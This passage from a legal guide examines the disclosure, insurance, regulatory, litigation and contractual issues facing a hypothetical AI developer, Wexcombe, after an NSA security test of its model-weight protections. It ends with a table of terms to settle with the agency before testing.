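A publicly traded company must disclose an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The Attorney General can delay disclosure by up to 30 days if it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, then by another 30, and in extraordinary circumstances by 60 more. The company requests a delay through the FBI and should do so as soon as it judges the incident material. F5 obtained a delay in 2025.

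The trade groups asked the SEC in April 2026 to abolish the incident rule. The rule still seems to be in force, though the commission is rewriting much of what public companies must disclose. A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) describes proposals on executive pay, quarterly reports and shareholder votes.

An older SEC rule keeps classified information out of filings, but it doesn't allow a company to say something misleading instead. After Russian hackers broke into the software company SolarWinds, the SEC sued it, partly over a security statement on its website that the company's internal assessments allegedly contradicted. In 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case but let the claims about that statement proceed, and the SEC dropped the remaining claims in 2025. Wexcombe doesn't have to publish its findings, but it shouldn't advertise strict access controls while svc-evalsync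 can open the weights. The law against securities fraud also covers private share sales, so this matters even if Wexcombe isn't listed.

#### Customers and insurers

What customers learn depends mostly on their contracts. Many business customers require notice of a breach, but a test isn't a breach. Some also ask for a summary of recent security tests, so Wexcombe should check whether "recent tests" includes one by the government.

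Insurers' questions are harder to answer, because a false answer could void the policy. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy, alleging that its customer had misdescribed how widely it used multi-factor logins, and the customer agreed to the cancellation. Suppose an application form asks whether Wexcombe knows of any serious unrepaired weakness. The head of security has read the Secret finding but can't mention it, and answering "no" would be false. The least bad answer is probably a sentence the NSA has already approved, such as "we are limiting what our internet-facing servers can reach". If no answer would be both truthful and safe to disclose, he should leave the question unanswered and let the insurer decide whether to exclude that risk.

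#### Regulators of frontier AI

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights. They may redact it to protect cybersecurity or national security, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. They must report a theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury. They therefore don't have to report a red-team test, although a finding could show that a published framework was untrue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

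The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity, and the European Commission can demand documents showing that they do. The EU's voluntary code of practice gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. Wexcombe can't give the Commission a Secret finding, but the Commission can fine a developer that withholds what it requested. Even an unclassified US report may carry a marking that restricts foreign readers, so the company needs the NSA's written permission to share its version with foreign regulators.

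### Findings in court

Companies often hire outside experts through a law firm after a breach, hoping to keep the experts' report out of any lawsuit. US courts protect documents prepared because of litigation, but not those a business would have produced anyway.

In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give plaintiffs the security firm Mandiant's report on the bank's 2019 breach, although Mandiant had investigated under a new agreement with the bank's lawyers. The bank already had Mandiant under contract for much the same services. It first paid for the investigation from a fund for critical business expenses, and it sent the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants.

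In 2021 a court in Washington ordered the law firm Clark Hill, which a client had sued over a hack, to hand over a report on the incident. Clark Hill argued that one contractor had handled the technical response and another had written the report separately for its lawyers. The judge found little evidence of that division. The firm had shared the report with its IT staff and the FBI, and the report contained pages of advice on improving security.

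These rulings are discouraging for Wexcombe's plans. A finding written to help an engineer fix a problem is almost by definition a business document. The credit bureau Experian kept a similar report private in 2017, partly because its own repair team never received the full version. Wexcombe can't withhold the full findings from its repair team without defeating the purpose of the test. It can put its lawyers' opinions about liability in separate documents and keep the findings factual, assuming that a plaintiff may read them.

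#### A known weakness as evidence

A weakness the company knew about and didn't repair helps a plaintiff prove negligence. US judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Limiting the svc-evalsync account might take an engineer two days, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. If a theft through the account would cost customers $10 million, skipping the repair looks careless once the chance of a theft exceeds 0.024%. Refusing to replace the remote-access product for $3 million would be unreasonable only if the chance exceeded 30%. Real cases are less exact, and customers would first have to show that Wexcombe owed them a duty, but postponing the cheap repair clearly carries the greater legal risk.

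This happened to Equifax, another credit bureau. In March 2017 the government warned companies of a critical flaw in a widely used web program. Equifax's security team ordered staff to patch it within 48 hours, but nobody checked that they had. Hackers used the flaw to take personal data on about 147 million people. The Federal Trade Commission's case centered on Equifax's failure to act on the warning, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay at least $575 million.

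Not testing leaves weaknesses open to thieves, and a court can blame a company for failing to look for them, though some lawyers may still conclude that not testing is safer. Federal evidence rules give companies some protection by barring plaintiffs from using repairs made after an injury to prove negligence, but plaintiffs can still use a warning that came before the injury.

In November 2026, President Trump's AI task force discussed ways for infrastructure companies to reveal vulnerabilities "without fear of legal consequences," according to CNA. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes a bill for a board that would investigate major cyber incidents, and nobody would face liability based on its findings. The bill concerns attacks that have already happened, so it wouldn't cover a red-team report.

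#### Secrets at trial

A plaintiff who sued Wexcombe would have trouble obtaining the Secret finding. The government can invoke the state secrets privilege, which keeps evidence out of court if disclosing it would endanger national security. The Supreme Court recognised the privilege in 1953, when the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Court upheld the government's refusal without reading the report, which became public decades later. It described poor maintenance and contained little that looked secret.

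Only the government can claim the state secrets privilege, but it can do so even in a lawsuit between private parties. In 2015 a judge in New York dismissed a shipping magnate's defamation suit against an advocacy group after the government intervened to claim the privilege. The government did not publicly explain what the secret was. The privilege could also prevent Wexcombe from proving that it had followed the NSA's advice if customers accused it of neglecting its remote-access server.

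Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), criminal defendants may gain access to classified information through the Classified Information Procedures Act. For example, a Wexcombe engineer charged with stealing the weights might seek the findings to support his argument that anybody could have used svc-evalsync. A judge can let prosecutors substitute an unclassified summary, but can dismiss charges if the summary wouldn't be fair and the government won't release the original.

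Wexcombe itself is more likely to face a civil claim than a prosecution. If it sold services to the government and certified that it met a security standard, but the findings showed that it did not, the Justice Department could sue for up to three times the government's losses.

### Terms to settle before the test

Few of these problems have a good solution after testing ends. The table lists terms that Wexcombe should put in its agreement with the NSA.

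| Subject | What to write | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Which systems, accounts and dates the test covers, with consent from cloud providers | Anything outside the scope may count as an unauthorised incident |
| Ownership | Wexcombe's logs, settings and engineers' notes remain its own, even where they record the test | Nobody can later treat them as government property |
| Independent discovery | Wexcombe may use and publish what it knew before, or what people without access find later | The company doesn't have to argue the point from scratch |
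| Sharing | Which text may go to customers, insurers, investors, auditors and foreign regulators | Someone may need an answer within days |
| Public records | The NSA marks Wexcombe's information as confidential and warns it of any request | The company can object before a release |
| Other agencies | Who else receives the findings, and whether they may use them against Wexcombe | A regulator's copy is the most dangerous one |
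| Real intruders | Who tells whom, and who asks for a delay in disclosure | The four-day clock may start during the test |
| Lawsuits | The NSA will consider confirming, in unclassified words, what it advised and when | Wexcombe may need to prove that it followed the advice |

The NSA will resist some of these terms. It can't promise that other agencies will ignore evidence of a crime, and no contract overrides FOIA. The terms on other agencies and lawsuits will be the hardest to obtain. If the NSA refuses the term on other agencies, Wexcombe should at least insist on knowing who gets a copy.

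Wexcombe also needs the agreement signed by an official who can bind the agency, with written proof of that authority attached. Courts don't hold the government to promises by officials who lacked the authority to make them, even if the promises were sincere. An informal agreement with the leader of the test team may therefore not be enough, even if it covers everything in the table.
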